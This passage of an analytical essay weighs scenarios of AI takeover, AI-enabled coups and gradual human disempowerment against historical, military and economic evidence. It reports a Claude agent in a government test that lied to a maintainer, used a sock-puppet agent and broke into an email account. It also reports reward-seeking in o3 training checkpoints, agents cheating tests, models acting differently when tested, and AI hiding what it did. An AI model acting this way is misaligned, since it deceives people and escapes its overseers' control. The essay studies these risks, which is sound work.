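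Chan and colleagues limit the argument by distinguishing cyberspace, where attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, from biology. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Buterin's filters would avoid much of this delay if people installed them beforehand. He concedes that much of what he proposes may be unrealistic if superintelligence arrives soon, and that his case gets stronger the later it arrives.

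Buterin's case also depends on the defenders' AI being trustworthy. If every company's systems have similar faults, the second-strongest AI may help the strongest. He argues persuasively that an attacker would not automatically win, but the defences he describes mostly don't exist yet, and an intelligence explosion within the next year or two would leave little time to build them.

### Armies, electricity and repairs

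People who have served in armed forces tend to find takeover stories less plausible. Steckler once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of this equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most American weapons need people to operate them and have no internet connection. The United States has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Most drones that the military calls "AI-enabled" use narrow software rather than general-purpose models, and still need crews to launch them.

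Steckler thinks an AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or induce leaders to order their forces to stand down. It could seize enough weapons only after the military had replaced much of its equipment with machines that AI controls, and the US military replaces equipment slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. War can speed up replacement. Ukraine was building more than a million drones a year within three years of Russia's 2022 invasion, though people still piloted most of them.

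This evidence counts strongly against a robot army appearing by surprise, but it is much less relevant to whether leaders would stand down. A president who believed a threat, or who had come to trust an AI adviser, could neutralise a great deal of equipment with one order. Steckler replies that subordinates would have to comply, and that each necessary event makes the scenario less likely. The chances do multiply within a single route. If all events are independent, a route that needs four events, each with even odds, works about 6% of the time, but at least one of three such routes works about 18% of the time. In reality the routes are not independent, because each requires an AI that wants power, and Steckler's objection is strongest if that motive is unlikely.

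Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, examines physical logistics in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh complains that authors treat the world like a chessboard, on which the more intelligent player always wins and nobody needs to explain how. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and a simultaneous attack across the world requires preparations that somebody may notice. These are good reasons to doubt that machines could replace humanity within a few years, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could gain control, since an AI in control could use human supply chains.

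Digital minds will probably need human technicians for years. Even in Binder's simulation of a robot boom, electricity generation takes about four years to double. Erdil, interviewed by Patel alongside Kokotajlo, expects AI by the end of 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Repairing a transformer in a storm is much harder. Superintelligence could shorten the wait by designing better robots, but people or existing machines would still have to build the first ones.

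Until machines can replace them, the people who keep the servers running could in principle refuse to work. To do so, they would have to know what was happening and act together, which confusion and threats would prevent. Human dictators also depend on the workers they oppress, and some have ruled for decades. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 likewise gains control before it has built its own industry, and turns on humans only afterwards.

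### Cortés and Pizarro

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo offered historical evidence that a small force can take over a much larger society within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argued that modest advantages in technology and experience were enough for the invaders to win, even though they began with far fewer people and resources.

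Historians now give a few hundred Spaniards much less of the credit for the conquests. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital alongside tens of thousands of native allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. In 1520 the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city and killed more than half his men, and the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Smallpox then killed the next Aztec emperor and a large part of the population.

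Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and several peoples who resented Inca rule joined the Spaniards. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

Kokotajlo also chose expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons, but only four of the men reached Spanish territory again, eight years later.

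The fuller history weakens the analogy with Bostrom's single leader, which wins through its own superiority, and fits Christiano's account much better. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to think they were using Cortés against their enemies, and they kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but Spain came to govern them too. A government or company that allied with a powerful AI to defeat a rival might make the same mistake.

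Smallpox helped the Spaniards defeat the Aztecs, but digital minds would have nothing like it unless they made it. The Spaniards also had a homeland that no Aztec army could reach, whereas humans own and guard the data centres that digital minds would run on. However, the gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence could be far wider than any gap between Spaniards and Aztecs, who were equally intelligent. The Spanish conquests show that a divided society can fall to a small force with an unfamiliar advantage, but they don't show how often this would happen.

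### Why an AI might want power

An AI can have a reason to seek power even if it doesn't hate people or love power. Money, computers and freedom from interference will usually be useful to it whatever it is trying to achieve, and it can't achieve much after somebody switches it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

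Suppose an AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that its top choice is one of the nine, so staying on is usually best for achieving its goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

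The phrase "at random" is the weak point, because developers choose what to reward and can reward an AI for accepting a shutdown. Many goals are also small. An assistant whose only goal is to finish today's accounts gains nothing from ruling a country. Even an ambitious AI has to weigh the gain from a takeover against what it could get by cooperating and the risk of losing everything if it fails. Turner's results also concern perfect planners, which current AI systems are not.

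Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, think these replies will fail. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that the goals are very likely to be wrong, and that this would be lethal. The first claim is plausible, because companies already train agents to complete long tasks despite obstacles. The second is much less certain, since a system can have slightly wrong goals and still care about people.

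The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that by 2070 people could build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks (65%), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), and that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (40%). He then estimated the chance that some systems would seek power in very damaging ways (65%), that this would end in permanent human disempowerment (40%), and that the result would be an existential catastrophe (95%), each assuming the steps before it:

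0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Companies have since made great progress on the first two steps. Treating those two steps as certain and leaving his other figures unchanged also gives about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the AI systems' motives and whether humans could stop a damaging attempt before its effects became permanent.

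Christiano's argument is based more on how companies train AI than on abstract reasoning about goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so the model may learn to pursue things that go with high scores, such as passing a check, instead of what its developers wanted. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, Christiano wrote in September that such a model could have reasons to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it had done.

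Digital people might seek control for the same reasons humans do, because a faithful copy of an ambitious person would be ambitious. But the copy might also keep the original's conscience and affection for friends and family, which an AI may never acquire.

### The motives of current systems

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had set a Claude agent a challenge. To complete it, the agent posted malicious code on a public site, and a human who maintained the project got in its way. The agent lied to the maintainer, used a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into an email account. It was trying to complete its task rather than take control, but it used deception and unauthorised access for the reason that instrumental convergence predicts.

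*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more direct test of what reinforcement learning teaches. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted.

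This supports Christiano's mechanism, but a model that tries to get high scores is not necessarily dangerous. As long as developers control the grading, they can steer the model by changing what earns a high score. The danger comes when the model is powerful enough to take over the grading. The experiment also left out the safety training that released models receive, so it shows the tendencies that training has to counteract rather than those of released models.

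In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR gave as its best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. The main reason was the models' limited abilities, more than safeguards or training in good values. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

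This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. Tests of behaviour may also become less reliable, because AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the tester is looking for, as Christiano said in a lecture that Gibbs describes.

In everyday use, though, current models are mostly helpful and polite, and people disagree about how much weight to give this. Patel calls this an important dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who agreed on more than he had expected. They discussed whether superintelligent systems would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders, and whether AI would become less nice as it gained power. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil does not expect AI to kill everyone in that time.

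Good behaviour in millions of ordinary conversations is evidence against the idea that almost any training produces an AI hostile to humans. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could take over at little risk to itself, because no current system has had that opportunity. Until it arose, a model that cares about people would behave the same as one that has learned that being nice earns high scores. The agents that deceived or hacked people did so under pressure to succeed at difficult tasks, and companies increasingly want to use AI in this way.

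### People who use AI to seize power

Humans could also use obedient AI to take control from other humans. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate, and their refusal has been one of the main protections against coups. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI could remove this protection.

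Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify conditions that would make this more likely:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* A head of government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve that person, in ways that are hard to detect.
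- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have AI for planning, hacking or weapons design while everyone else has much weaker systems.

People could use military AI to stage a coup, or use AI to assist a conventional coup or gradually weaken democratic institutions. Davidson and his co-authors recommend setting rules for legitimate uses of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several independent groups the means to resist. For example, an army could require its AI systems to refuse illegal orders and let outside inspectors test them for hidden loyalties.

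nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Its inputs are largely guesses, and the ranges around it are wide.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company would first have to overcome its home government, which is well placed to notice the threat and able to act against it. This ranking seems right while governments control the police and the army, though a government that can't understand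 what a company's AI is doing may not notice the danger in time.

Solving the problem of AI motives could make coups easier. An AI that always obeys its owner is no threat by itself, but it is the ideal soldier for a dictator. Building AI to refuse some orders protects against dictators, but people have to trust its judgement about which ones to refuse. Davidson and colleagues favour rules such as obedience to the law instead of to any individual, which are a reasonable compromise if developers can make AI follow them reliably.

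A human coup could also turn into a takeover by AI. A ruler who governed through AI soldiers and officials would depend on them completely. If they turned out to be disloyal, the ruler would already have removed the people and institutions that might have resisted them.

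## Losing control of decisions without a fight

People could also lose control without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and every system followed its instructions.

### Why institutions serve people

Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because people make them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. Consumer spending, which people mostly fund from their wages, equals about 70% of GDP. Governments, even dictatorships, need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

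If AI did nearly all the work, institutions would no longer depend on people in this way, and deliberate forms of influence, such as strikes and boycotts, would weaken too. A strike can't hurt an employer with no human workers, and people without wages have little money to withhold.

Oil-rich states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Norway's example supports the paper's proposal to start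 taxing AI use before governments stop needing their citizens.

### Why people would keep delegating

Humans could lose control without anyone intending it, because competition rewards whoever delegates most to AI. A company whose managers review every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately. A government that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fear falling behind its rivals.

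People also stop preparing for work that they expect AI to do. Students avoid the subject, employers stop training beginners, and after some years few people can do the job or judge whether AI is doing it well. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects companies to freeze hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*

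Human workers could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that teams of people and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone. If the assistants shape what these teams produce, the work could drift away from human values while humans still officially do it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose that people direct 99% of spending and AI systems direct the other 1% independently. If human spending grows by 5% a year and AI spending doubles every year, then after ten years:

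people: 99 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 161

AI systems: 1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024

people's share: 161 ÷ (161 + 1,024) ≈ 14%

People are 63% richer than they were, so many of them may see nothing to complain about. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a more direct route, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. This route is less plausible than the one in which people get richer, at least while elections still matter, because governments would have to let most of their voters go hungry.

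Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because ideas needed human minds to spread. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an ideology going with few human believers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

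Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical future in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever algorithms recommend.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can just as easily work against people as for them, so the state might not correct the economy, and voters might not correct the state. For example, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying. If the state taxes those profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for money.

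### Getting what you measure

Christiano described a related problem in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. AI learns by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true, and easier to train it to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes.

At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it with a better one. As the economy gets more complicated, they need AI for this too, and that AI also works towards something measurable. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. He also imagines police who make people feel safe by hiding their own failures.

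Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

The essay also describes a worse possibility, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Eventually, even if there had been no fighting, a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignored it.

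Today's AI agents already cheat to pass tests, so the measurement problem is real. But people have long managed institutions that chase bad targets, such as schools that teach to the exam, and have often reformed them. Christiano's argument depends on AI making bad targets harder to correct more quickly than it improves people's ability to correct them. An AI that could manipulate one investor could also explain the manipulation to another, if someone had trained it to be honest.

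### Votes for copies

If digital minds gained the vote, they could take control by winning elections. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives full rights to two groups of digital people, each with 1,000 members. Members of one group copy themselves every month, members of the other do so every two months, and each copy can vote immediately.

| Month | Votes of the faster group | Votes of the slower group | Faster group's share of all votes |
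|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 8,000 | 0.06% |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 64,000 | 4% |
| 17 | 131 million | 362,000 | 57% |

Five months before it gains a majority, the faster group has about 4% of the vote. In a country that votes every four years, it could go from a tiny minority to a majority between two elections. The slower group ends up with almost no influence, so anyone who cares about winning has a reason to make copies quickly.

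Such growth would need enough hardware to run 131 million digital people, which is far out of reach if each one needs thousands of chips. It becomes a practical concern only once digital people are cheap to run, and only if the law lets them vote.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that refusing them votes would be hard to justify. They consider a principle under which two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A faithful copy of a citizen would then have as strong a claim to a vote as the original. Shulman and Bostrom suggest several ways to prevent copying from deciding elections:

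- *Shared votes.* People who copy themselves would have to share their voting power with their copies. In the example, the 1,000 originals and all their copies would still have 1,000 votes between them, or 1/131,072 of a vote each after 17 months.
- *Limits on copying.* The state could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone making a copy to deposit enough money to support it.
- *Sympathetic voters.* People could create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to protect the rights of humans.

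Making copies of a person share one vote is the most direct way to stop a group from gaining power by copying itself. Requiring a deposit for each new copy would protect the welfare budget, but a rich group could pay the deposits and outvote everyone else. However, vote sharing doesn't cover newly designed minds that aren't copies of anyone. It also becomes harder to defend after copies have lived apart for decades and disagree, because each is then a separate person with only a tiny fraction of a vote.

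Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. They think societies would restrict reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. This is a fair test of a rule that applies to everybody, but a weaker defence of designing digital minds to be content with humans having special privileges. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would wrong the minds. Designing minds this way would also require developers to reliably give them lasting values, which nobody yet knows how to do.

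Equal welfare payments raise the same difficulty. A government that pays 100 million people $20,000 a year spends $2 trillion. If 10 billion digital citizens also qualified for an equal share of that budget, each person would receive about $198 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human.

### Changing people's minds

Digital minds wouldn't need the right to vote to control elections if they could decide how humans voted. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how close AI is to being able to do this.

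*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above AI's average.

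AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 factual claims, compared with 12 for the restricted version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

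AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers when each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

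In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

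The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. On a broader measure of attitudes, the hidden effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. The mentions were also short. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income did not change their minds more. Users rated the secretly persuasive version as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot pushed harder might lose customers.

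The results are compatible, since Velez and colleagues also found a large effect when people set out to discuss the issue. AI is very persuasive in an argument, but most people rarely argue with it about policy. This is reassuring if a company secretly adds a political instruction to a popular chatbot, but less so if it trains a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

Neither study tested the situation that matters most for gradual disempowerment, in which a minister or company director asks AI for advice every day. The minister would raise the subject and want a detailed answer, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for a chance to influence them. It would also matter less if that influence faded, since a decision can take effect long before the minister has second thoughts. But a minister can ask several rival systems and have staff check the facts, though this only helps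 to the extent that staff can check them without AI.

### The case for delegating

People often delegate without losing control. Shareholders hire managers, patients trust surgeons, and governments rely on experts whose work no minister fully understands. If humans own the machines, they receive the profits and get richer when the machines do better work. In the spending example above, people lose influence only because AI systems decide independently how to use their growing income, which owners could forbid.

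Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep gaining through investments or public payments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, responds to the objection that letting AI run corporations would speed up disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that governments can redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs. Redistribution is a good way to address poverty, but it doesn't determine who makes the decisions. Ownership could give people control over decisions, but only if they own something and can still tell whether their instructions are being followed.

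Pensioners are evidence against the claim that institutions serve only people they need. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies try hard to please them because they vote. This suggests that legal rights can outlast economic usefulness. But the workers who support pensioners have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI workers might have no such reason to be generous to humans, who would then have to rely on developers to make AI that respects people's rights.

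Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Expecting AI to take over could also provoke major conflict before AI is capable of taking over, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

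The criticism is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but people could still lose. Protesters in one country can't stop delegation to AI in another, and a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police. Chan and colleagues note that spreading AI widely could help preserve checks on power, since citizens, courts and opposition parties would have capable systems too.

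Much therefore depends on whether people use the authority they still have. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. If owners and voters could see these figures rising, they would have a reason to act while companies still needed human staff and governments still needed taxpayers.

### Taking decisions back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this standard, a country that lets AI run its tax office has not lost control if it can still hire and train people to replace the system.

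Taking decisions back from AI would probably become very disruptive long before it became impossible. A government that switched off its AI might have to ration electricity, lose trade and fall behind its rivals to recover powers that most voters did not miss. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined handing the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. They would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone from undoing the change. If AI systems count as people, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

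Human regimes also resist change, but they have always had to outlast their founders. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a constitution interpreted for ever by ageless digital minds, as if American judges could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They concluded that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values, and to run institutions that pursued them, for millions of years and plausibly far longer. One of their reasons is that computers can correct errors in stored information. Suppose that an institution keeps five copies of a mind and regularly replaces any that differ from the majority. If each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others, the chance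 that at least three are corrupted at once is about:

10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, and with 11 copies it falls to about one in two billion. Human institutions have nothing comparable, because no one can restore a drifting civil service to the exact state of its founding year.

A ruler of digital people could stay in power by reprogramming the virtual world they live in. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes software that blocks any change of power or resets the world to an earlier state. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the server, unless it was light years away from anyone who cared. The same methods could prevent dictatorship or guarantee basic rights for ever.

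In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his wider argument and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The error calculation gives one reason for caution, because it assumes that faults are independent, but identical minds share blind spots. Preserving a mind exactly also doesn't guarantee that it will interpret an old rule sensibly in circumstances the rule's writers didn't foresee.

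Competition is a larger obstacle to lasting lock-in. A regime that never changes may lose to one that does, so lock-in probably requires a single dominant power or a binding agreement among all the strong ones. For now, the argument is convincing only on the technical point that age and imperfect copying would no longer bring a regime down.

### Would succession be a loss?

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, doesn't think people should try to prevent a handover. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a talk in which Sutton gave as premises that the world has no agreed view of what should happen, that people will eventually create true intelligence, that it will surpass today's human intelligence, and that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. In the abstract of another talk, *The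 future of AI*, he describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton also objects to keeping AI under control on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and warned against holding them in an inferior position. He prefers decentralised cooperation to central control, for both people and AI.

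Sutton's premise about power is doubtful, since the most intelligent people seldom govern. Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that a handover was likely. Whether to welcome it depends on what the successors are like. Someone might gladly leave the future to wise and happy digital minds but be appalled to leave it to systems that feel nothing, or to a single regime that never changes. Sutton's own preference for decentralisation is a reason to oppose such a regime.

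Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise between humans and digital minds that can live far better on the same resources. Digital minds would get 99.99% of all resources and humans would keep 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, whoever has it, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of an economy full of digital minds would far exceed all of today's wealth. But the agreement would be hard to sustain, since humans would depend on vastly more powerful minds continuing to honour it.

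## How long humans would have to react

Anyone who wanted to prevent a takeover, or to set terms for a peaceful handover, would have limited time. This reaction window runs from the first warning that people could recognise until humans can no longer change the outcome. Faster progress in AI shortens it. So does secrecy, because governments and the public can't respond to something they haven't heard about.

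### What opens and closes the window

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several deadlines that people often confuse: when AI could take over AI research, transform the physical world, visibly take charge or kill everyone. The time to react ends at what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, when human decisions stop making a practical difference. That could come well before a visible takeover. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI system gains control long before it attacks, so waiting for an attack would mean reacting too late.

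Mowshowitz expects humans to gradually lose the ability to change course, so probably nobody would know exactly when it had become too late. Gradual disempowerment would make that moment even less clear, because taking decisions back from AI would get steadily harder.

With AI, the start of the window is also hard to identify, because there is no obvious milestone and a model that is a little better at research than the last one looks much like it. Digital people would come with obvious warnings, since researchers would probably emulate a mouse before a human, and scanning a human brain quickly would take thousands of microscopes.

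### Progress behind company doors

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published on 4 December 2026, charts the company's models going back to 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, drew attention to the last three points, which were models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier, which also included an unreleased model from November.

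A delay of a few months in what outsiders know matters more when progress is accelerating. In the growth model's worked example, software becomes 512 times as good in 17 months once AI does all the research. Suppose a government starts drafting a law on the first day and needs a year to pass it. When the law passes, the software is about 13 times as good as at the start, and it reaches 512 times five months later. If the government hears about the automation four months late, the law passes only about one month before that level is reached. The model doesn't treat 512 times as a point of no return, but the example shows why most of the change could come in the last few months.

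Chan and colleagues point out that the laws now requiring AI companies to report on their work leave this gap open, because they either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company must measure. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". Inspectors given access may not be able to share what they find, as METR discovered when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. Kinniment and colleagues found that tests of public models also help less than they used to.

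The size of training runs now looks less useful as a warning sign than it once did, even though big runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide. Karnofsky's calculation assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations to train. According to 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the state of the art. Those models can't do everything a person can, but AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and a warning threshold near 10³⁰ operations would not yet have been reached.

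This also matters for California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later rounds of training as well as the first, so the law may still cover some of the models McCandlish described. But lawmakers chose the threshold to single out the most powerful models, and it would no longer do so reliably.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

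In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, which would give people a clear warning. Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be slow in this sense.

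Growth that speeds up smoothly passes the test easily. If output grew by 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% in four successive years and then by 100% in the fifth, the first four years would already have more than doubled it:

1.05 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.50 ≈ 2.35

Christiano's estimates are now much more alarming. In an interview with Patel published on 16 November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI companies don't slow down. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because of METR's findings at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

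If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply that Christiano expects superintelligence to lead quickly to a takeover at least three times in ten:

10% ÷ 33% ≈ 30%

The estimates are still compatible with a slow takeoff as the old test defines it. Factories take years to build, so even after superintelligence arrived, output might double over four years before it doubled in one. But if superintelligence arrived by November 2027, the economy would almost certainly still be growing at about its usual rate. The four-year doubling would come later, possibly after humans had lost control. The doubling can serve as a warning only if AI transforms the economy before becoming too powerful to control, and Christiano now thinks there is a serious chance that it won't.

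### What forecasters expected in November 2026

Headlines usually leave out the conditions that forecasters attach to their numbers. The figures in the table come from Patel's interviews with Christiano and with Erdil and Kokotajlo, from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and from Mowshowitz.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (16 November) | About 1 in 3 for superintelligence within a year | Companies do not slow down |
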